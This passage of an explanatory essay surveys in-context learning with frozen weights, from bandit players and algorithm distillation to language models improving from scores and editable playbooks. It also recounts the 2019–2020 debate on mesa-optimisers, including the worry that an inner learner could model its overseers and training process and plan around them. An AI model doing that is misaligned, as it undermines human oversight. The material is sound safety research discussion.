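The transformer does improve, rather than merely copying the look of improvement by acting randomly at first and more purposefully later. The goal's position is new and only the reward reveals it, so an agent that became more purposeful on a schedule would go straight to the wrong square. The dispute is about how general the rule behind the improvement is.

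Several of the findings fit either view. Marks's rule also needs a context long enough to include the previous episode. It would also be quicker than the source agents, because it needs only one success, while they adjust their weights gradually.

A bandit experiment is harder to explain away. The transformer learned to copy histories of UCB playing 10 arms for 100 pulls. In training, the odd-numbered arms were the better ones 95% of the time, and at test the even-numbered arms were. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed bandits, while RL² did much worse than it had on bandits like those in training. Wang, Chandra and Zhang cite this experiment as evidence against memorisation. The evidence is a little weaker than that suggests, because the even arms were still better 5% of the time in training.

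The difference between the two networks is consistent with how they were trained. UCB treats all arms alike, so learning to copy it would do little to make a network favour the odd arms. RL² was trained to maximise reward, and favouring the odd arms earned it more reward during training. The result shows that the copied rule doesn't depend on particular arms. But a fairly simple rule could also do well on such bandits, so this is not yet evidence of a general reinforcement learning algorithm.

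Marks says that if a transformer trained on Dark Room could learn a substantially different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes, that would be strong evidence of an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues did use tasks with keys and doors, but the transformer they tested on them had trained on tasks of the same kind.

Later work suggests that a network can learn to adapt without ever seeing another agent improve. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, point out that algorithm distillation needs complete learning histories from many tasks, which are hard to get. Their method uses records of mediocre play. Simply imitating these would produce a mediocre player, so they give each recorded action a weight in training of

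exp(A / η)

where A, the advantage, is how much more reward the action leads to than the recorded player's average choice in that state. The constant η controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of −1. The advantages are unknown, so a second transformer estimates them from the records.

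The resulting network matched Thompson sampling on bandits and did well on two navigation and two robot-control problems. Dong and colleagues describe it as extracting information about the task from its context and then choosing an action that suits the task. That description is closer to Marks's interpretation than to the idea that the network copied a learning algorithm. The result shows that a network can improve across episodes without copying a learning algorithm, but it doesn't show whether Laskin and colleagues' transformer copied one.

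### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

It is not very surprising when a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like one. Xie and colleagues are more intrigued when a network does so after training only to earn reward or predict values, like the 2016 networks trained on bandit tasks.

DeepMind used rewards to train its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues tested AdA and human players on 30 hand-written tasks that had been kept out of AdA's training. Both scored higher when they had more attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few attempts.

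"Human timescale" refers to the number of attempts, not skill. To allow for systematic differences between AdA and people, the researchers also plotted scores relative to the best that each kind of player achieved. These curves are medians over the 30 tasks. Both AdA and people adapted on most tasks, but not all. AdA had practised extensively in this simulated world before the test.

Still, AdA partly answers the complaint about narrow tasks. Its hand-written tasks can differ in much more than the position of a goal, and they didn't come from the process that generated the training tasks. But the two sets may have a lot in common, and a network can adapt very quickly if it only has to recombine what it has already learned.

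### Language models that see their own scores

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, which wasn't designed as practice at bandits or mazes. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked whether these models can still improve by trial and error. Their method gives the model a problem, scores its answer, and then presents the problem again with all its earlier answers and their scores. A short instruction tells the model either to try something completely different or to use its earlier attempts to get a higher score. In one version the two instructions alternate, and in another the model chooses between them.

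One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attempted 100 of these problems, up to 50 times each. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each step of an answer 0, 1 or 3 according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. In one example with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model began with 10 − 4 = 6, which scored 3. It then tried 13 − 6 = 7, which scored 0 because 7 and 9 can't make 24. The scores showed that the second step was the mistake, so the next attempt could keep the first step and continue with 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24.

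Another test, ScienceWorld, has 30 simulated science experiments, such as boiling water, in which the environment itself gives rewards for completing parts of the task. This test used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The table compares the method with Self-Refine and Reflexion, which use written criticism instead of scores, and with independent attempts. All figures are for the best attempt on each problem.

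| Method | Game of 24 solved | ScienceWorld score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Scores, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Scores, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

The gain on the Game of 24 is large, but the model generated its own scores, so it learned nothing from the outside world. It may be better at judging a step than at choosing one, in which case the scores let it use that judgement. On ScienceWorld, the gain over Self-Refine is much smaller, but the reward carries information from outside the model.

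The method also did well in a writing task, where a separate automated judge preferred its stories to those of Reflexion 59% of the time and to the best of the independent attempts 94% of the time. The results in mathematics were mixed. On problems from AIME, a competition for American school students, the open model Qwen3-32B solved 22.5% without any of these methods, 43.3% with Self-Refine and 46.7% with scores. With the model's longer reasoning mode switched on, Self-Refine led by 83.3% to 80.0%. If there were 30 problems, as these percentages suggest, the two methods differed by only one problem in each comparison.

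### Do the scores matter, or only the extra attempts?

A model could improve without learning from its scores, because fifty attempts give it many chances and an instruction to do something different stops it from repeating the same mistake. Song and colleagues therefore ran versions of the experiment without useful scores. In one, they set every score to zero. In another, they removed the scores and always told the model to try something different. Performance dropped without useful scores, and the version that only asked for something different did significantly worse than the full method, even when the researchers counted its best attempt on each problem. Performance also dropped when the context held only the last three attempts.

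So the scores add something, but these controls are not ideal. A string of zeros also suggests to the model that every attempt has failed. A stricter control would shuffle the real scores among the attempts, so that the model saw the same numbers but not which attempt earned each one. Song and colleagues' comparisons of performance didn't include this control.

In their most convincing experiment, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended, and asked it to write the abstracts. They scored each attempt by the share of the real abstract's wording it contained. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With the scores in its context, the model kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

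The model could not have memorised these abstracts, and its only information about them came from the title and the scores. It must have used the scores to work out which wording to keep. However, this kind of score doesn't penalise extra words, so part of the gain may come from longer abstracts. Learning that longer abstracts score higher would still be learning from reward, even though it isn't what the researchers wanted the model to learn.

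Song and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-32B responds internally to the scores. They labelled past answers at random with a score of 1 or 10 and measured how strongly the model attended to each answer. They examined 2,048 attention heads, the parallel units that weigh earlier text, and found that 597 responded reliably to the score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. More of these heads favoured low-scoring answers than high-scoring ones. So the model processes the scores as well as the text of its earlier answers. The experiment doesn't show how this attention affects the next answer.

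### Where language models fell short

Language models have done worse on bandit problems than the 2016 networks did. Song and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, write that language models often needed artificial help and still could not compete with standard algorithms. Unlike the 2016 networks, though, the language models had not practised on thousands of bandits beforehand.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a related problem that needs no exploration. In each round, the model divided its bet between two options and then saw the loss for each. Regret is the model's total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight. The model does well if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

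In most of the tests, including repeated games against other language models, regret grew slowly enough for this. GPT-4 sometimes did better than two standard algorithms, which favour the option with the lowest total loss so far but hedge or randomise their choices. In tests lasting 500 rounds, the researchers gave GPT-4o running totals instead of the full record, and it did less well. When the losses were drawn at random from fixed ranges, doubling the number of rounds multiplied its regret by about 1.8, compared with about 1.5 and 1.4 for the two algorithms.

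The totals also leave out the order of events, which can matter. In one test, the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 did very well with the full record and badly with the totals. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had found in 2024 that such summaries were key to success on ordinary bandits. The two results are compatible, because an ordinary bandit's payoff rates don't change, so the order of the pulls is irrelevant.

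Park and colleagues then found two simple cases in which GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo failed. In one, the better option alternated but the losses were noisy. In the other, the option the model favoured always carried a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0. A player that puts everything on one option each round therefore loses 10 every time, although sticking to the better of the two options would have lost at most 5 per round on average. In both cases, the tests gave no good evidence that average regret was shrinking.

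Transformers trained specifically to reduce regret succeeded in both cases. The weakness came from training, not the architecture, as it did with the RL² network that learned to copy the Gittins player. The models that failed were also from 2023 and 2024, so their failures are a poor guide to how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

### Learning a task or recognising it

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did arithmetic better when the prompt contained a few solved examples. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that it was recognising arithmetic rather than learning it. A few sums can hardly teach addition to a model that has never seen it, but they can show a model that already knows how to add what the user wants, which is called task location.

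The same doubt applies to Song and colleagues' results. Arithmetic puzzles, stories and competition mathematics are familiar kinds of task for a language model, and so is writing abstracts, even though these particular abstracts were new. The model did learn from reward, but it learned an unknown answer to a familiar kind of problem rather than a new kind of task.

Outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial language model's training data, so this question is hard to settle by studying one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K random Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each next symbol after the current one. They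 varied K to see when the transformers would learn to handle chains from outside the training set.

When K was small, the network identified which training chain had produced the sequence and used the probabilities it had stored for that chain, so it failed on new chains. When K was large, it used what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. At intermediate K, the network first learned this general method, then switched to recognising the training chains after more training. The general method lasted longer as K approached an upper threshold, and halving the distance to the threshold made it last about four times as long. Above the threshold it appeared to last indefinitely, probably because the network could no longer store so many chains reliably.

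To trace how information flowed through the networks, the researchers then replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. The two methods used different circuits. In the general method's circuit, the first layer marks each symbol with the one before it, and the second layer finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and reads off what followed. The recognition circuit combines evidence from the whole sequence into a compact code for the chain, which later processing uses to look up the stored probabilities.

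So whether a transformer learns a task or recognises it depends on how varied its training tasks were and how long it was trained, and the answer can change during training. Recognition needs a shorter sequence than the general method to predict well, so very fast adaptation, like AdA's on some tasks, could be a sign that the network is recognising a task from its training.

Gibson and colleagues' networks are tiny and only predict symbols, so their thresholds don't apply to language models. The circuits are also an imperfect test, because in a simplified model with certain designs, the recognition circuit could handle new chains too. A code that can take many values may describe a chain the network has never seen, much as the Hochreiter network for quadratic functions stored continuous values instead of picking from a list.

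### Lessons stored as text

Some language agents keep what they learn in written instructions. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, study agents that work with a playbook, a structured set of rules that the agent reads before each task. After an attempt, a language model called the reflector examines what happened and writes a diagnosis. Another step, the mutator, then edits the playbook. In symbols,

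Δ = g(τ, r, C), and then C ← f(C, Δ)

where τ is the record of the attempt, r its result, C the playbook, g the reflector, Δ the diagnosis and f the mutator. No weight changes.

Vassilyev and colleagues compare the diagnosis to a gradient and the edit to a training step. They note that the comparison covers only their roles, since a diagnosis can be vague or wrong in ways that a gradient can't. Editing a playbook still shares some familiar problems with training. A playbook rewritten after one unusual failure can swing back and forth, and a rule added for a new case can overwrite one that worked. The researchers borrowed remedies from ordinary training, such as learning from several tasks at once, replaying old failures and keeping a history of earlier edits. These improved on strong existing methods in three benchmarks, which tested using apps, researching online and judging answers. Remedies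 that improved the diagnosis helped most consistently.

This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that scores alone worked better than written criticism. They argue that a model's self-criticism can be false, and that the errors build up over repeated attempts. But their model tried the same problem repeatedly, so it could learn directly from its earlier answers. A playbook has to help with tasks the agent hasn't seen, which requires turning particular failures into general rules. The two groups also used different models and benchmarks, so their results don't show which kind of feedback is better.

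Frozen-weight learning therefore covers several arrangements:

| System | What carries over between attempts | What turns it into better actions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind bandit player | Activations of 48 units | The trained network |
| Algorithm distillation | A raw record of recent episodes | The trained network |
| Song and colleagues' method | Earlier answers and their scores | A language model, with instructions to explore or exploit |
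| Reflective context learning | An edited playbook | A language model, with a programmed cycle of diagnosis and editing |

An agent with a playbook, like other agents that keep notes, is only weak evidence of a learning algorithm inside the network. But it does show that frozen weights put no firm limit on how long an agent can keep learning, because the playbook remains when the context is cleared.

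Text is also easier to examine. A researcher can delete one rule from a playbook, run the agent again and see whether its behaviour changes. To do the same with the bandit player, the researcher would first have to find out how its 48 activations encode what it has learned.

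## Is an inner learner an optimiser in its own right, or a good set of heuristics?

Whether the bandit player is a mesa-optimiser also depends on what those 48 activations are doing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term and defined it by what happens inside a network. Getting better at a task with frozen weights is outward behaviour, and much of the dispute is about how much one can infer from it about the network's internal workings.

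### What makes something an optimiser

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A route planner that compares journeys by length is an optimiser. So is a training algorithm, which searches through possible weights for those that earn more reward. If the training algorithm, called the base optimiser, produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below" and is used as the opposite of "meta".

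Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its structure, not its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but never compares ways of doing so, because its designer did that. They think most image classifiers are similar, because training has optimised them but they don't optimise anything themselves.

In the game with two arms and two pulls, behaviour alone can't show whether a program is an optimiser. One program could work out the expected total for every possible plan and choose the plan with the highest, while another could just store the three-line table. Both would pull the same arms in every game, but only the first is an optimiser. Any system acts as if it were maximising something, so acting as if it were maximising reward doesn't make a program an optimiser. A brick, for example, perfectly maximises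 an objective that gives 1 for doing what the brick does and 0 for anything else.

They also warn that "mesa-optimiser" refers to the network itself, if the algorithm it runs is an optimisation algorithm, and not to a subagent, a smaller agent that has formed inside the network. Phrases like "a second learner inside the first" make this easy to forget. The bandit player has one set of weights and one stream of activations, and nobody has found a separate part of it with plans of its own.

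### How close did the bandit players come?

Hubinger and colleagues published their definition in 2019, three years after the first bandit-playing agents, and they discuss both the DeepMind experiments and RL². They write that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any machine learning work at the time. Scholl later quoted this sentence to support his own reading, but left out the word "seems".

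The passage is more cautious than that quotation suggests. It attributes to the researchers the claims that the DeepMind network implements its own optimisation procedure and that RL² does reinforcement learning internally. A footnote elsewhere in the paper is less cautious and cites RL² among work demonstrating that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. But the paper also says that mesa-optimisation is likely mainly in more advanced systems. It would be hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimiser, according to the paper, because researchers can see little of what networks do inside and have no general and precise definition of "optimiser".

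### When would training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect inner search in some settings. Their main argument is about the variety of situations a network meets. Training effort can go into tuning responses in advance, or into building a network that works out a response when it meets a new situation. They measure this effort in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration.

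Suppose an environment has N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x), and training divides whatever is left among the N situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. The searching isn't divided by N, because the network can apply all of it to whichever situation it is in. To see the effect, take the invented values P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x².

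| Situations (N) | Best amount of inner search (x) | Total bits per situation | Total with no inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With ten situations, inner search is barely worth having. With a thousand, training does best to spend everything on it.

This is a toy model, as the paper says, and its central assumption fails for the bandit players. They met thousands of different machines but did not need a separate policy for each, because one compact rule, based on the wins and losses so far, works for all of them. The paper makes a similar point about tic-tac-toe, where simple rules give perfect play and search would add nothing. An inner learner develops only if the tasks differ in some hidden way, but the argument for inner search requires them to differ so much that no manageable set of rules covers them.

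Other pressures can favour either search or heuristics. A preference for compact networks favours search, because a method for solving any maze takes fewer instructions than a list of every turn in one very long maze. A limit on computing time works against search, which takes longer than applying a rule. Memory relaxes that limit, since a recurrent network can carry unfinished work from one step to the next.

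Shah expected training to favour heuristics over search, because training selects strongly for efficiency and heuristics use less computation. A later critic found this ironic given OpenAI's o-series, language models that do better when they use more computation on each answer. These models weaken the assumption that networks must always answer with little computation, but they don't show that the extra computation is a search in the sense of the definition.

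### The dispute of August 2020

Scholl's post summarised Botvinick's account of the DeepMind work and called the result a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation. Scholl also took it as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce mesa-optimisers. The researchers had apparently not set out to build an inner learner, and the three conditions they named (memory, reward training and a series of similar tasks) are very common. If those conditions were enough, mesa-optimisers might be hard to avoid. The post alarmed some readers and became one of the most popular on the forum AI safety researchers used.

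Nevan Wichers, a reader who commented, thought a very simple rule might explain the results. For example, in the task with two photographs, 90% of the time the network could pick the image that had given the most reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Such a rule doesn't consider possible actions and rate them by an objective. Wichers also saw nothing special in the network receiving its last reward as an input, because the reward is just another observation to the network, and any agent that can't see its whole environment must act to find out about the rest.

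The rule is too crude if taken literally. On a two-armed machine, it would keep pulling the worse arm at least 5% of the time forever. If the arms won 80% and 30% of the time, it would average at least 0.025 fewer wins per pull than always choosing the better arm, whereas the DeepMind network tried both arms and then settled on one. The rule also wouldn't learn faster when payoffs became volatile. Another participant pointed to the Bayesian research, which suggests that these networks keep track of sufficient statistics and then apply a fairly simple decision rule to them. That describes the networks better, but Wichers's main point still holds, because counting wins and losses and applying a rule to the counts is not search.

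Shah joined the discussion after the claim had spread to a second post, by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. He pointed out that, by basic theory, the best policy must use the history, and that reinforcement learning, when it works, tends to find something close to the best policy. Anyone who knows both would have predicted the result, so seeing it should not change their mind about anything else. He compared the bandit player to a network that plays the video game Pong and looks at where the ball is before it moves the paddle. Both networks act on what they have observed, and nobody calls the Pong player's response a newly emerged algorithm.

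Shah accepted that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but he objected to treating this as news about mesa-optimisation, which could mean two things here. If it means that the network's weights encode a search algorithm, the experiment offers almost no evidence, because the researchers only measured how well the network played. If it means that a trained policy can learn without changes to its weights, any intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning will do this, since a system that couldn't learn quickly would hardly count as intelligent.

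Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 definition, agreed with him. He saw nothing new in the result and didn't consider it evidence about the internal structure of models. He voted for Scholl's post anyway, because he wanted the forum to engage more with academic research. He also thought RL² was a better example than the work Scholl had described. This confused Scholl, who asked how the same experiments could be the closest existing thing to mesa-optimisers and yet provide no evidence about mesa-optimisation. The claims are compatible. A network that learns within a task is a sensible place to look for inner search, but playing well doesn't show whether it searches.

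### How much should the result change anyone's mind?

Shah's argument can be put into numbers. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to the idea that reward training tends to produce networks that search internally. If it does, the bandit network will almost certainly learn to play well, say with probability 99%. But a network of heuristics would probably learn to play well too, say with probability 97%. After seeing the network succeed, the probability of the tendency towards inner search should be

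(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.97) = 0.297 / 0.976 = 30.4%.

All the numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Evidence changes a belief only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and here it is almost equally likely under both.

A reader who didn't know the theory might have expected heuristics to succeed only half the time. Replacing 97% with 50% in the same calculation gives 45.9%, a large change. One participant suggested that both reactions could be reasonable, because people who know reinforcement learning should learn nothing from the result, while others may learn that something like an inner learner arises more easily than they had thought. Shah agreed, though he was unhappy that so many people on an AI safety forum were in the second group. Strictly, those readers have mostly learned that heuristics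 work better than they supposed, and once they correct that mistake, their estimate should return to about 30%.

Scholl reasonably asked why the DeepMind researchers had presented the result as a discovery if it was so obvious. Several of them had published on machine learning before. Shah accepted this as evidence against his claim that specialists would find the result obvious, but he noted that the OpenAI researchers behind RL² had not claimed to be surprised. They had written as people who had found a way to make a method work. Researchers' surprise is in any case poor evidence about a network's internals.

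### Mazes and brains

Scholl also argued that some of the networks' behaviour was difficult to explain without search. He couldn't easily imagine how the RL² maze agent could find its target quickly and reliably without doing something that deserved to be called search. He also mentioned the two-step task, an experiment designed to detect look-ahead planning, which needs separate treatment.

The maze argument uses "search" in two senses. The agent searches the maze in the sense that it walks around until it finds the target. The definition requires a search inside the network, among possible routes or actions, before the agent moves. A person who follows the left-hand wall of a maze searches only in the first sense. An imperfect memory of where the target was would explain RL²'s maze results without any comparison of routes.

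His other argument drew on neuroscience. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex much as a reward algorithm trains a recurrent network. The prefrontal cortex is widely thought to be important for planning. If both ideas are right, something very like meta-reinforcement learning has already produced a network that searches in the brain, the only highly capable general learner we know of. The DeepMind networks might differ from the prefrontal cortex mainly in size, so larger ones might come to search even if these did not.

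Unlike the bandit scores, this argument at least gives a reason to expect search. But it is only as strong as the theory behind it, and the later experiments on mice gave mixed support to the part about dopamine. Evolution also shaped the brain before any dopamine signal reached it, so if the prefrontal cortex does search, reward learning may have only tuned machinery that was already there.

Scholl was puzzled by his own account, because if brains routinely contain one optimiser inside another, he would expect people to suffer catastrophic conflicts between the two more often than they seem to. He suggested that the inner systems may not be very powerful. Another participant replied that such a conflict needn't look like a malfunction, since people with quite different aims still find it useful to eat, earn and stay alive.

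By this stage Scholl was joking that he had become a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah pointed out that, taken seriously, this view would make every generally intelligent network a mesa-optimiser by definition, because any such network can learn quickly. The claim would then be true whatever any experiment showed. For the word "search" alone, I would say that a broad definition settles the question in advance, and that the bandit experiments never tested the question under a narrow one.

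### Steering without searching

Demski had already argued that the definition left out an important class of systems. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he separated two things that people call optimisation. A selection process can try many candidates, evaluate each one, and keep only the best. Training a network in a simulator works like this, and it doesn't matter if most of the early candidates are terrible. A control process has only one path through the world. It can't undo an action, and each action counts towards the result and changes what it can do next.

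His examples run from the inert to the sophisticated. The last row applies the same two questions to the DeepMind network.

| System | Does it use feedback to steer? | Does it compare options internally? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No |
| Plant | Yes, in complicated ways | No |
| Guided missile | Yes, with a simple model of its target | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |
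| DeepMind bandit player | Yes | Unknown |

The missile can represent its target, predict where the target will be, and calculate a course from a formula. It isn't an optimiser under the 2019 definition because it doesn't compare alternative courses. Demski thought systems start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program.

He also classed bandits as a control problem, even though one pull doesn't affect the rewards available on the next, because every pull counts towards the player's total, including those made to test an arm. A trained bandit player is therefore a controller in its outward behaviour, but it may still work by selection internally, as a chess program does when it evaluates thousands of moves before making one.

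Even a hand-written bandit algorithm is hard to classify. UCB chooses the arm with the highest score. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is a search through the available options for the one that does best on an explicit objective, so a network that had learned UCB would qualify as a mesa-optimiser. But with two arms the search is a single comparison, which is not what worries people about mesa-optimisers. Finding such a comparison in the DeepMind network would satisfy the definition but provide almost no evidence about whether the network is dangerous.

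Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for Demski's criticism. They assumed that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### From mesa-search to mesa-learning

In his post of 18 August 2020, Demski applied the distinction to the frozen-weight results and added a third category. A mesa-searcher is a trained network that searches internally, as the 2019 definition requires. A mesa-controller steers towards an outcome without searching, like a thermostat with much more complicated rules. A mesa-learner keeps learning after its weights are frozen.

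He accepted Wichers's point that nobody had shown search in the DeepMind networks, but he still didn't think they belonged with thermostats. A thermostat applies the same rules to a new situation, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm can adapt to it and produce behaviour nobody anticipated. The inner learner might also build a model of its environment even if the outer learner had none. That would bring it closer to modelling the people and the training process around it and planning accordingly, which is the ability that makes mesa-searchers worrying.

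One critic replied that Demski underestimated thermostats, because most reinforcement learning algorithms are just a simple feedback rule attached to a model, and a feedback rule with enough layers can do very clever things. Another critic thought "mesa-controller" added nothing to "competent policy". A competent policy may search, learn, do both or do neither, so the three labels aren't alternatives. That seems right, and it makes Demski's categories more useful as questions to ask about a network than as a way to classify it. For example, we can say that the bandit player learns and steers without settling whether it searches.

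The discussion also covered networks that imitate a searcher by storing the answers a search would give. This is possible in principle, and such a network's behaviour would be just as concerning. Storing the answers is easy for small problems, but a problem described by 20 yes-or-no facts already has 1,048,576 possible versions, and each further fact doubles the number. Beyond a certain size, a network needs to be larger to store all the answers than to carry out the search, unless the search takes exponentially long. So if a network solved a vast range of unfamiliar problems, its behaviour would let us rule out a stored table. We still couldn't tell search from some other compact method, and bandits are far too simple for the argument to apply.

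### The rainy days

Demski wasn't sure that the bandit players were true mesa-learners either. They might just have learned a very good model of their tasks. He used the example of a network that predicts the weather to show how hard this distinction is to draw.

In the first version, it is usually sunny, but rain always comes two days at a time. The network learns to predict a second day of rain after the first, which nobody would call an inner learner. In the second version, rain can last longer, and a rainy day makes rain more likely the next day. After seeing one rainy day, the frozen network gets better at predicting rain, which begins to look like learning from a single example. In the third, rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, so the network's predictions of rain keep improving with each rainy day it sees. In the last version, the pattern itself changes over time. Sun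 and rain alternate for a while, then long spells of rain become more likely to end, then the weather repeats two days of rain and one of sun. To predict well, the network has to infer which pattern currently holds, and it has come to resemble a general learning algorithm.

The network doesn't acquire anything obviously new in kind at any point in this series. The coin predictor is an exact case of the third version, with rain in place of heads. Its probability for more rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 with each consecutive rainy day. We could describe the network as learning how rainy this place is or as knowing a fixed fact, that long spells of rain tend to continue, and the probabilities would be the same.

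Demski thought that a real difference might still appear as variety increased. At some point, a general method of adapting would become easier to learn than all the particular patterns, and he wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for networks that had reached that point. Before then, a network would only be doing task location. He doubted that GPT-3 had reached that point and said he had no idea whether the reinforcement learning agents had.

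He did think people were applying a double standard. When a reward-trained agent improved with frozen weights, they saw an inner optimiser, but when GPT-3 did so, they saw a program that continued patterns in text. He saw no reason to consider the inner learner more agent-like in one case than in the other. Some thought it important that GPT-3 had no recurrent memory, but it could reread its whole context at every step. Hubinger agreed, and thought that predicting text had every feature needed to produce mesa-optimisers. The one practical difference Demski saw was that a recurrent network controls what it writes into its memory, whereas much of a language model's context comes from someone else.

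### A difference of degree

Shah thought that the weather series was the right picture and that it was continuous. He said that a good conditional model and a general learning algorithm differ only in degree, and that human reasoning could be described as a very good conditional model. He had heard the claim, but not checked it, that networks trained on unfamiliar subjects such as DNA overtake human understanding with less computation. If so, gradient descent may deserve to be called general more than people do.

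Demski largely accepted the picture but drew the gloomier conclusion that, if there is no break, nothing will stop larger systems from moving further towards powerful mesa-learners. He first called the frozen-weight results significant evidence for mesa-optimisation, and later changed this to a small amount of evidence. Thinking through the series still made him expect more trouble with inner learners than before. He had previously imagined them as a rare and sudden event, though Shah wondered how else one could have thought about it.

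I think Shah's view of the evidence is compatible with Demski's view of the future. The bandit result can be entirely predictable and still belong to a trend that matters. As another participant noted, some safety arguments rely on a system being unable to do certain things. If it can learn while in use, it may gain abilities that nobody tested for. The problem would remain even if the system were limited to task location, because people can also misjudge what it can do with its existing knowledge.

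### What would settle it?

The people in the dispute wanted different evidence. Wichers and Hubinger required evidence from inside the network. A researcher would need to find activations that represent possible actions or plans, a process that scores them, and a connection from the scores to the choice. Changing a score should then change the network's behaviour in the expected way. Reading the options from the activations would not be enough, since Mikulik and colleagues could read useful statistics even from untrained networks. The DeepMind experiments of 2016 and 2018 include no test of this kind.

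If researchers did find such a mechanism, Shah's hypothetical reader could become much more confident that training tends to produce inner search. Suppose the chance of finding it were 60% if training does tend to produce inner search, and 5% otherwise. The same 30% belief would then rise to about 84%.

Answering Demski's question about general learning requires tests on tasks outside the training family, and the results so far are mixed. Rabinowitz's frozen network, trained only on fast waves, could not fit slow ones, which is evidence against a general learner. The transformer that had copied UCB did nearly as well when the better arms were reversed, which is slight evidence for one. Scholl was also willing to treat behaviour as evidence, provided it would be hard to produce without search.

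Later writers have used "mesa-optimisation" in both strict and loose senses. Von Oswald and colleagues use it in a sense closer to the strict one. They examined their transformers' internal workings and argued that the transformers perform gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as optimisation. It is less clear whether the networks represent their objective explicitly, because a network can take steps that reduce an error without computing the error itself. Marks instead asked whether DeepMind's algorithm-distillation transformer contained a general reinforcement learning algorithm, which is closer to what Demski called mesa-learning.

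Even those who keep to the strict sense disagree about what counts as search. In one later exchange, a participant called a program search-like to the extent that it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences. By that test, people aren't very search-like, because they consider perhaps a few dozen possibilities for a hard problem where a search program might evaluate millions. His opponent replied that listing options is only the crudest way to search, and that the test should be whether a program can take in any problem from a broad class and return a good solution. A bandit player could pass the first test by comparing two arms, but it would fail the second however well it played, because the only problem it can take in is which arm to pull.

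## Is there planning inside frozen networks?

Scholl's remaining evidence for inner search came from the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to distinguish planning from habit. A model-free decision-maker keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after seeing the result. A model-based one knows what its actions tend to lead to, and plans by working out the consequences of several before taking one. When a bridge closes, a model-based commuter avoids every route that crosses it, while a model-free commuter has to get stuck on each one before learning to avoid it.

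Training algorithms can also be model-free or model-based. The actor-critic algorithm that trained the DeepMind networks is model-free, because it strengthens actions that turned out well without modelling what they lead to. A network it trains might still choose actions in a model-based way.

### The two-step task

In the version that Wang and colleagues used in 2016, a game lasts ten rounds, and each round begins with a choice between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y 25% of the time, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The state that gives rewards more often changes at random from game to game, but each action's odds of leading to X or Y stay the same.

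If X is the generous state, action 1 wins 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and action 2 wins 30% of the time. A good player therefore has to find out which state is generous and then take the action that usually leads there.

Rare outcomes separate the two kinds of player. Suppose a player takes action 2, happens to end up in X, and wins. All its estimates started at 0.5, and it moves an estimate halfway towards each result. A model-free player credits the action, so action 2 rises to 0.75 and the player takes it again. A model-based player credits the state, so X rises to 0.75 while Y stays at 0.5. It then works out what each action is worth:

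action 1: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.69

action 2: 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.56

It switches to action 1, although it has just won with action 2. Researchers therefore measure how often a player repeats its first choice after each kind of round.

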